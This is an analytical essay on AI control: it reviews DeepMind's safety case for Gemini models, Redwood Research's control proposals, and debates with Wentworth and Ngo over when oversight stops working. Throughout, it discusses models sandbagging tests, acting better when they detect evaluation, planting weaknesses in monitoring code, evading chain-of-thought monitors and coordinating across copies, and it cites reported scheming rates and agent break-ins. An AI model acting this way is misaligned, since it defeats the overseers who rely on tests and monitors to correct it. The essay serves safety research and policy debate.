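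Barrett and colleagues conclude that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on tasks of this kind, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use. One reason is that a model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind looked for sandbagging by Gemini 3 Pro and found none, although some transcripts indicated that the model had identified its surroundings as artificial. A model that hid its ability well enough would have produced the same findings.

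### The external review

Six reviewers with backgrounds in safety engineering and AI spent about four person-months reviewing the safety case. They developed three counter-cases, which are arguments that DeepMind's conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence. One concerns the tests, and another challenges the claim that ordinary oversight is enough for people and would work equally well on AI.

DeepMind labelled its evidence about people "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that employee oversight had worked in the past, with no examples. They called this an intuitive analogy.

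The reviewers offer their own counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. They also mention Jérôme Kerviel's fraud at Société Générale.

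These cases are not equally strong. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's update was an accident, so it doesn't show that an employee could have caused the same damage on purpose and escaped blame. But a scheming model might not need to escape blame if a single approved change could do the damage. DeepMind's headline claim was also that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which is not limited to scheming.

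Kerviel is the best counterexample because he deliberately deceived his overseers and lost far more than $1 billion, although the many alerts about his trades show that he was not very good at hiding them. Robert Hanssen was not an exceptional spy either, but he evaded the FBI's ordinary oversight for years.

A good record with employees would be weak evidence even without these cases, because few employees try to do severe harm. Google has about 185,000 employees, so if 1 in 100,000 would attempt it, about two people would try. Oversight that stopped only half of such attempts would still have a 25% chance of stopping both, so the company could have a perfect record with mediocre oversight. If a model were misaligned, all of its copies might try, and the outcome would depend much more on how good the oversight was.

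The reviewers also doubt that overseeing AI is similar enough to overseeing people. They cite the speed and volume of AI systems' work, the faults that copies may share, and the possibility that many copies, each with narrow access, might together have almost the access of a network administrator. Deployment can also give a model some of the abilities that the tests look for. For example, a model that keeps notes between sessions can gradually learn about its surroundings, but DeepMind's tests mostly lasted a single session.

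A more serious difference is that AI systems increasingly help build the oversight. Google uses Gemini models to write and review code, including code for safety-critical systems. A misaligned model could leave small weaknesses in the monitoring or testing software, which a more capable successor could exploit months later. Barrett and colleagues rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but rising. An employee who wrote the software that monitors the staff would pose a similar problem, but an employer can usually give that job to someone else, which may not be possible if copies of one model do most of the programming.

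They think a route that involves no bad intent is much more plausible. As a model does good work, staff give it more freedom and check it less, until they no longer understand the systems they are responsible for. The second step of DeepMind's argument could then become false without anyone deciding to weaken oversight.

The third counter-case is that a test result doesn't show that the company will maintain its oversight under commercial pressure, or that a later version will behave like the one it tested. DeepMind expected its argument to hold for immediate successors within four months. But the argument depends on models lacking planning ability and awareness of context. Developers are working to improve both because they make AI systems more useful, which steadily weakens the argument.

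DeepMind had already acknowledged several of these problems in the safety case. It said that a model might write code humans can't understand, act too fast for its overseers, or receive weaker oversight because good oversight is expensive. It still thought the argument would hold in the near future. DeepMind clarified the main claim for the reviewers and had a chance to comment on their draft, but it does not appear to have published a reply.

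The evidence in DeepMind's safety case deserves a stricter test than an academic exercise would, because DeepMind used the same reasoning to play down a worrying finding in its November report on Gemini 3 Pro. There is still a reasonable defence of DeepMind. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro or published it only as research. They say that its gaps reflect the state of the field, and they praise DeepMind for setting out the argument clearly enough to criticise. The November report also describes this way of assessing misalignment as exploratory and attaches no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

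### When a model passes parity in one skill

DeepMind's current framework, from April 2026, sets a level of stealth and situational awareness at which, without further safeguards, DeepMind can't rule out a model "significantly undermining human control". Once a model reaches that level, DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. If necessary, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

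It isn't clear how close current models are. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, notes that DeepMind reported gains in this area for that model but judged it too inconsistent to qualify, without giving details. Inconsistency is less of a handicap if the overseer doesn't notice failed attempts. Google DeepMind says it monitors the reasoning and actions of the newer Gemini 4 Argon and stops the model when necessary. The monitoring may be a precaution, so it doesn't show that Argon has reached the level.

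What a developer can still claim depends on which skill has passed that of the best employees:

| Where the model exceeds the best employees | What remains of the argument |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | It holds if ordinary oversight really does stop such employees and the company applies it equally well to the model |
| Situational awareness only | It holds on the same conditions, but depends entirely on the tests of stealth |
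| Stealth only | It depends entirely on the model lacking even basic situational awareness |
| Stealth and situational awareness | It gives no assurance |
| Programming or hacking only | It no longer covers harm through work that reviewers can't follow or attacks they can't recognise |

The last row shows why a claim of human parity has to cover every skill that could defeat the overseer, not just those the developer chose to test. A model that writes programs its reviewers can't follow might still score below people on all of DeepMind's stealth tests.

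A model can still be unsafe if it falls just short of the best humans at evading oversight. A company may have only a few employees who are outstanding at this, and most of them wish it no harm. But if a model reaches their level, every copy has the same skill. DeepMind might not notice when this happens because the human scores are so uncertain.

When a model passes parity, the developer loses one reason for confidence and has to find another in the strength of its safeguards or in what the model tends to do. Passing parity doesn't show that the model is dangerous or that oversight will fail. A nuclear plant might also repel attackers stronger than its design basis threat, although nobody has promised that it will.

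Evidence about a model's tendencies is hard to use in place of an argument from inability. Under its framework, DeepMind can accept the risk from a model at the framework's stealth and awareness level if the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated tester pushed harder. The models usually behaved better when they recognised they were being tested. Greater situational awareness, which weakens the argument from inability, would therefore also make good behaviour in tests less convincing.

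## Why AI control proposals stop at early transformative systems

DeepMind expected its argument from inability to hold for successor models within four months. Researchers who propose AI control also limit their claims, but by the system's ability rather than by date. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* claims that companies could control "early transformatively useful AIs" without any fundamental research breakthrough, even if the AIs tried to defeat the safety measures. It predicts that control alone could not ensure safety for wildly superintelligent systems, and that developers would also need alignment or another method that depends on what is happening inside the model.

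### Where the limit lies

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt described the systems that AI control is meant for in Daniel Filan's interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024). These systems would do enormously valuable work but could cause enormous harm if nobody took precautions. A system that can't do much harm poses no safety problem, and people should leave a dangerous system switched off if it isn't very useful. Shlegeris claimed that the first systems to be both useful and dangerous are reasonably likely to be controllable.

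The upper end of the range depends on what people can understand. Greenblatt said control requires that a person could recognise a system's harmful actions after long and detailed study. He thinks control is very unlikely to work, at least with current technology, if a system can write code that still looks normal after such a review but does something no human would have conceived of. A system can be better than people in some fields and remain in the range, as long as it does nothing completely incomprehensible.

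Shlegeris gave a more concrete benchmark in his talk *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (2025). He described AI that helps a company as much as if all its staff thought and worked ten times faster, while its computers ran no faster. He told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that such a company might have 1,000 research staff and 100,000 copies of its newest model, each running about 16 times as fast as a person. He suggested 2028 as a possible date.

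The limit has become less sharp since then. Shlegeris has written that control techniques probably also reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, though he admits the phrase is vague. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a summary of a conference that Redwood Research held with the research organisation FAR.AI, describes two situations in which control might reduce risk the most. In one, a system that programs better than any person hacks its data centre or sabotages the training of its successor. In the other, a superintelligence turns out to be power-seeking, and its developer tries to contain it. The second goes well beyond early transformative AI, but control's proponents say only that control might reduce the risk from a superintelligence, and still don't promise to make one safe.

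Google DeepMind's safety framework has a comparable limit. For models that are good at stealth, one safeguard it suggests is monitoring their written reasoning. This works only while a model needs to write its reasoning down and the overseer can follow it.

AI control proposals stop at early systems for four main reasons. Three are problems that arise when the subject is much more capable than the overseer, and the fourth is that control may only be needed temporarily.

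### The testers have to be good enough

Developers test control measures by having a team attack them. Greenblatt wants this team to look for the best plan that any AI system could follow, as cryptographers do when they test a cipher, rather than guess what a particular system would think of. If the team can't find a plan that works, the developer has some reason to trust the measures.

Testing can show that a company's defences will stop a subject only if the testers are about as good as the subject at finding weaknesses. Suppose the defences have weaknesses ranging in difficulty from 1 to 100, and the testers find and fix everything up to 70. A subject that can find weaknesses up to 65 has nothing left to exploit, but one that can reach 80 can exploit every weakness between 70 and 80. The testers would report the same results in both cases.

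Testers can make up for some lack of ability with better information and more time. For example, *ControlConf 2026* reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, with substantial access to its staff and infrastructure. An AI insider would usually know less about the defences and would have to avoid getting caught. Testers can therefore be less capable than the AI as long as these advantages outweigh the difference, which becomes less likely as the gap grows.

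The developer could also ask the subject, or a copy of it, to attack the defences. Shlegeris suggests doing this with AI systems as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. The tester would then be as capable as the subject, but a scheming model might hold back to leave weaknesses unreported. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would therefore have to rely on training that makes a model try its hardest. This may be easier than making it trustworthy, because the developer can score each attack and reward success. If such training works reliably, the testers need not fall behind, and this reason for limiting control proposals to early transformative systems becomes much weaker. But as with DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro, the developer might not be able to tell whether the model was still holding back.

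### Trusted overseers fall behind

Much of the proposed oversight relies on AI systems that the developer already trusts. Shlegeris calls a model trusted if it is too incompetent to scheme. In 2024 his example was GPT-4, partly because it gave poor answers when he asked how it would seize power.

This kind of trust limits how capable the overseer can be. If models could begin to scheme at 100 points on some scale of general ability, the best trusted overseer would stay just below 100, while the newest model might score 110 one year and 180 the next. A stronger model couldn't replace the overseer, because it would no longer qualify as trusted. Redwood Research therefore says that control depends on a small enough gap between the most capable AI systems and the trusted people and models that oversee them.

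A developer can slightly raise the limit on how capable a model it can control by training a trusted model specifically to spot misconduct, or by giving that trusted model better records. Using an untrusted copy of the newest model as an overseer removes the limit, but the developer then needs some way to stop the copies from cooperating. A third option is to find other reasons to trust a stronger model, for instance by inspecting its internal calculations, but the developer's argument would then rely on evidence that the model is aligned, and not on control alone.

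I think this is the strongest of the reasons, because it follows from the definition of a trusted model and doesn't require forecasting what a superhuman system could do.

### Routes that nobody listed

A control plan covers the kinds of harm its designers have thought of. Shlegeris told Filan that the actions that could lead to disaster are probably concentrated in a few places, such as commands run on the company's computers. A model that spends months on a mathematical proof can therefore work with little interference. When Filan asked, Shlegeris agreed that this "definitely" assumes the model isn't so much smarter than people that it could do harm just by writing a mathematics paper.

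A model might also become superhuman at one dangerous skill before anyone expects it. Filan pointed out that language models sometimes get much better at a task without being trained for it. He wondered whether a model that learns to predict human writing might become unusually good at understanding people, and therefore at manipulating them. Greenblatt ranked such sudden gains among his top five concerns about control, but he had seen little evidence of a model acquiring an important skill far beyond its other abilities. Shlegeris added that only a few skills would seriously threaten control, and only at an extreme level. Greenblatt thought such a model would probably have become very useful earlier, when its general understanding was weaker.

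Events since 2024 give this answer mixed support. Models have mostly improved at many things together, as Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected. But GPT-6 Astra already seems better at working through problems without written reasoning than researchers had forecast for 2028. An overseer who had planned to rely on written reasoning until then would have lost some of that protection two years early, even though the model is not wildly superhuman in general.

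### A temporary method may be enough

Control doesn't need to work on superintelligence if early systems can help find something that does. Its proponents hope to get a lot of safety research out of these systems while they are still controllable. In Greenblatt's fairly modest version of the plan, the goal is AI systems that are trustworthy and capable enough to replace everyone working on safety, but not superintelligent. Developers could then stop relying on control and leave the harder problem of superintelligence to those systems.

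Shlegeris also works on the early period because companies will probably use these systems whether or not they trust them. He told Wiblin that he would be surprised if researchers could get the estimated chance of scheming below 5% by then. A company with less careful competitors might deploy the model anyway. Shlegeris compares his work to harm reduction and thinks safety researchers give too little thought to what a company should do if it has a small safety budget and no intention of stopping.

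This is a good reason to develop control, but it doesn't show that the temporary period will end well. At some point the developer has to decide that a new system no longer needs controlling, and may base that decision on research the controlled systems produced. Safety research is among the hardest kinds of work to check, because an error may have no visible effect until someone builds the system it concerns.

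### Wentworth's objection

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth centres his essay *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) on this weakness. He accepts the limit that proponents describe and argues that most of the danger falls outside it.

In Wentworth's simplified picture of the future, early transformative AI comes first and is roughly as able as people. Superintelligence comes later and will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody has already solved some hard technical problems. The main job of early AI is to help solve those problems, so the main way it can fail is by producing a solution that doesn't work.

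Wentworth thinks that if an early AI gives its developers a flawed alignment plan, the flaw will usually be unintentional. In his scenario, a company asks its early AI for a way to align superintelligence, and the AI produces "slop", his term for work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company can't test the solution on a real superintelligence without taking the risk it wants to avoid. Its staff believe they have succeeded, build the next system and discover the mistake too late, if at all.

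Wentworth compares this to an image search for baby peacocks that returned AI-generated pictures of tiny birds with fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but someone who has never seen one can't easily tell. People can eventually check the pictures against a real bird, but they will have to decide whether the solution is right before they can observe a real superintelligence.

Several variations lead to the same result. The AI might flatter the safety team by finding clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas. The team might ask the AI to criticise its own proposal and get criticism that sounds thorough but misses the fatal flaw. Managers might want the appearance of safety, or a large organisation might implement a simplified version of a good idea. Someone might correctly establish that the AI isn't scheming and take this as evidence that its answer is sound.

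Wentworth says that many researchers put the chance of early AI scheming successfully at between 2% and 20%. He finds that range sensible but thinks most of the risk lies elsewhere. He also doubts that methods for preventing early scheming will carry over to superintelligence, and control researchers mostly agree. He thinks adding more stages between early AI and superintelligence doesn't help, because each generation would have to get the next one to work on the real problem.

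Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, has a similar worry about applying results from weaker models to stronger ones. He told Tom Reed in June 2026 that he expects a "phase shift" when models pass human level, and that all the evidence so far comes from models below that level. He recalled a DeepMind project from about 2022 in which researchers had trained a model to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions properly but would write racist poems. That model was weak by current standards, and Irving allows that better models may generalise better, but he doesn't want developers to count on it.

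### Shlegeris's reply

Shlegeris called the essay a reasonable account of control's main limitations but did not think it justified giving control less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thinks stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research is clearly worthwhile, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to ignore the problem. He added that getting useful research out of a scheming model is part of control, although Redwood Research had so far mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes.

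His best argument, made in a later exchange, is that slop would be much harder to deal with if the AI systems were also scheming. A team that can barely recognise an honest mistake in safety research is even less likely to recognise a deliberate one, so any scheming in the first stage would add to the danger in the second.

Wentworth answered that scheming probably won't be the main obstacle at that stage. The models might not scheme, or might fail to cooperate with each other. Simple measures such as reading the chain of thought might still work well enough. About eight months after the first exchange, he wrote that the two had found where they disagreed but had never properly argued about it.

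One reader tried putting numbers on the dispute. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% in the first stage and 99% in the second. A billion dollars spent on control halves the first risk to 5%, and a billion spent on alignment lowers the second to 98%. The chance of getting through both stages is then

| Spending | Calculation | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 90% × 1% | 0.90% |
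| A billion dollars on control | 95% × 1% | 0.95% |
| A billion dollars on alignment | 90% × 2% | 1.80% |

The reader concluded that both were worth the money, since even a small increase in humanity's chance of survival is worth a lot. But on these figures alignment does 18 times as much good, which supports Wentworth. This result depends on his pessimism about the second stage. If the second risk were also 10%, and a billion dollars halved it too, either choice would raise the chance of survival from 81% to 85.5%. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, which Shlegeris disputes.

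Evidence from 2026 supports each of them in part. According to *ControlConf 2026*, OpenAI had found various kinds of misbehaviour when it monitored its internal coding agents, but no scheming, which is closer to what Wentworth expected. However, his hope that reading the chain of thought would be enough looks weaker now that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

The attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, fits neither slop nor the usual picture of scheming. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research uses the term "fitness seekers" for AI systems that aim mostly to score well on the current task. He thinks they could still cause a catastrophe, for example through sloppy work on tasks that are hard to check. If he is right, the line between careless work and deliberate misconduct is less clear than Wentworth and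 Shlegeris's debate implies.

### Extending control step by step

The AI researcher Richard Ngo is more hopeful that the limit can be raised. The technology executive Emmett Shear had objected that anyone trying to control an ever more powerful enemy must eventually lose. Ngo replied that developers can start with controls that would contain a human-level system, then use each new system to help build controls for a slightly more capable one. AI could find more and more weaknesses in a company's software, and might one day write provably secure code. He grants that even this would not be a perfect guarantee.

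Ngo suggests that people should try to raise the level of intelligence at which disaster occurs, instead of each trying to solve the whole problem. If someone makes a company's servers 10% more secure, a system might need to be 1% more intelligent to escape. Thousands of such small improvements could add up.

A simple model shows when this would work. Let m be the margin by which the defences exceed the newest system's ability, r the rate at which that ability rises, and d the rate at which the defences improve. If r is greater than d, then

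time until the system overtakes the defences = m / (r − d)

Suppose that the margin is 20 points:

| Ability rises each year by | Defences improve each year by | The system overtakes the defences after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 | 2 years |
| 10 points | 6 points | 5 years |
| 40 points | 6 points | about 7 months |
| 5 points | 6 points | Never |

Shear is right if ability always rises faster than the defences improve, in which case Ngo's approach only delays the defences' failure. If AI helps the defenders enough, they may stay ahead indefinitely. The model treats ability and defence as single numbers, but a company could improve its software security quickly while its reviewers fell further behind on research they can't understand. Ngo's examples come from software security, where someone can often test a repair or even prove that it works, but there is no comparable way yet to judge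 a proposal to align superintelligence.

Another reader objected that ability might jump instead of rising steadily. A defender of control replied that the approach can cope with quite fast progress, but only if developers can make a system slightly more capable and test it before going further, and can train it to show its full ability in those tests. Developers would also have to meet the second condition to use the system itself as a tester.

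### What each side assumes about speed

Wentworth, Shlegeris and Ngo make different assumptions about what happens after early transformative AI arrives:

| | Assumption about speed | If progress is slower than this |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Companies build superintelligence before anyone finds the flaw in their solution | People have longer to find the flaw, although the solution may still be hard to check |
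| Shlegeris | Much more capable systems follow soon after the tenfold speed-up | There is less need to prepare for early scheming in advance |
| Ngo | Defenders have time to use each system before the next one arrives | Each step becomes easier |

Shlegeris acknowledges that his case for preparing now depends on an assumption: he expects much more dangerous systems to follow before governments have had time to react to the first failures. He doubts that the first AI systems to speed up a company's staff tenfold could take over the world, though they might be capable of a catastrophic biological attack. If progress stalled at that point, he would be tempted to wait for something to go wrong, such as a rogue AI taking over "some small country, like France", after which he thinks everyone would take AI insiders seriously.

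Fast progress makes it more important to have control measures ready, but it also shortens the time for which they will be useful. Several talks at ControlConf used a timeline in which AI can do a programmer's whole job by mid-2028 and artificial superintelligence arrives by mid-2029. The forecasting model behind these early dates gives them only about a one in four chance of being met. On that timeline, control would have about a year to produce the safety research that justifies it. Irving also thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, but he says it could take 10 to 20.

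### Whether the systems of 2026 are in the range

Shlegeris's tenfold benchmark can be turned into a share of the work. If AI does a share f of a company's research work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to do 90% of the work. Shlegeris gives this figure himself but warns that the calculation is naive. Among other things, it leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. If they review all of it, and reviewing takes a tenth as long as doing it, they spend 10% of the original time on their own work and 9% on reviewing, so the speed-up is only about 5.3. With full review, the company would reach a tenfold speed-up only if AI did everything except the review, so companies that want to go faster will be under pressure to check less.

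No company is known to have reached this benchmark. METR attributed most of a near-doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to AI. A doubling would mean that AI was doing about half the work if labour were the only input, but research also needs computing power, so progress probably rises more slowly than labour. If progress grows with the square root of labour, for example, doubling it would take four times as much labour. Anthropic would then still be well short of ten, but closer than the near-doubling suggests.

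OpenAI's success rates for its research agents also suggest that the company is moving toward the benchmark, but they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give the agents, not all research at OpenAI. The volume of work is far below that in Shlegeris's scenario, where a company has 100 copies for each member of staff. If those copies ran all day, they would do 300 eight-hour days of activity per person. OpenAI reported 5.7, about a fiftieth of that, but its figure had grown elevenfold in five months. Growth at that rate would close the gap in under nine months, though it would require much more computing power.

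There is also evidence that the systems of 2026 are less useful than these numbers imply. Naam argues that popular measures exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Designing evaluations requires judgement and is close to the work that control's proponents want early systems to do. A model that speeds up programming but can't design a good safety test would hasten the next generation of AI more than it would help anyone prepare for it.

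The leading companies are probably at or near the beginning of the period for which Shlegeris and Greenblatt designed control, though unreleased models may be further into it. The 2026 systems are already dangerous enough to need precautions, as the break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations showed, although the known damage falls far short of a catastrophe. They also seem less capable than the strongest systems control was designed to handle, since people could understand what the agents had done in the known incidents once they looked. The problem was usually that nobody looked in time.

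### How slowing down would change the period

Irving thinks governments should slow AI development now, and ideally should have done so earlier. He describes several options. Any government can work on its own defences against biological and cyber attacks. Companies close to training a very dangerous model could pause for a few months and move people and computers to safety work. The most ambitious option is a treaty among several countries for a longer slowdown. He thinks agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough to slow the leading developers.

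In the model of defences and ability, a slowdown reduces r but may reduce d by less, because defenders can keep learning to use the systems they already have. Irving similarly thinks people could spend ten years finding better economic uses for existing models. If the same is true of security and safety research, slower training would let the defences gain on the newest system. A pause would also give companies time to use safer methods that are two to ten times slower, presumably including much more thorough review.

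Lucius Bushnaq, another safety researcher, argued in the debate over Wentworth's essay that control needs a slowdown to achieve its purpose, because companies will use controlled AI to build superintelligence faster as well as to make it safe. If people without AI would need 20 years to solve alignment and 5 years to build superintelligence, speeding up both tenfold would reduce those times to 2 years and 6 months, so the solution would still come too late. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, and that he has never presented control as a complete plan.

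On the same figures, control and a slowdown could help each other. Without AI's help, the world would have to delay superintelligence by 15 years for alignment to be ready in time, but a tenfold speed-up would cut that delay to a year and a half. Governments might conceivably agree to the shorter delay, while 15 years seems unrealistic. The calculation assumes that AI helps with alignment as much as it helps with building more powerful systems, which is doubtful if models remain worse at work that is hard to check.

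Shlegeris told Wiblin it was "extremely implausible" that companies would respond to uncertainty about scheming with a long pause. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a company will sometimes hold back a model that behaves badly in tests. But that decision concerned public release, and control is mainly concerned with what models do inside the company.

Control could make a slowdown either more or less likely. One reader of Wentworth's essay worried that preventing small disasters would also prevent the alarm that might lead people to stop. Shlegeris replied that the same could be said of alignment research, and that control might catch a model attempting something terrible. Greenblatt told Filan that a company that catches its model doing this should stop, tell the world and let people decide carefully when to resume. He admitted that this might be too optimistic.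 A company that carried on anyway could at least study the attempt and see how close it came to succeeding.
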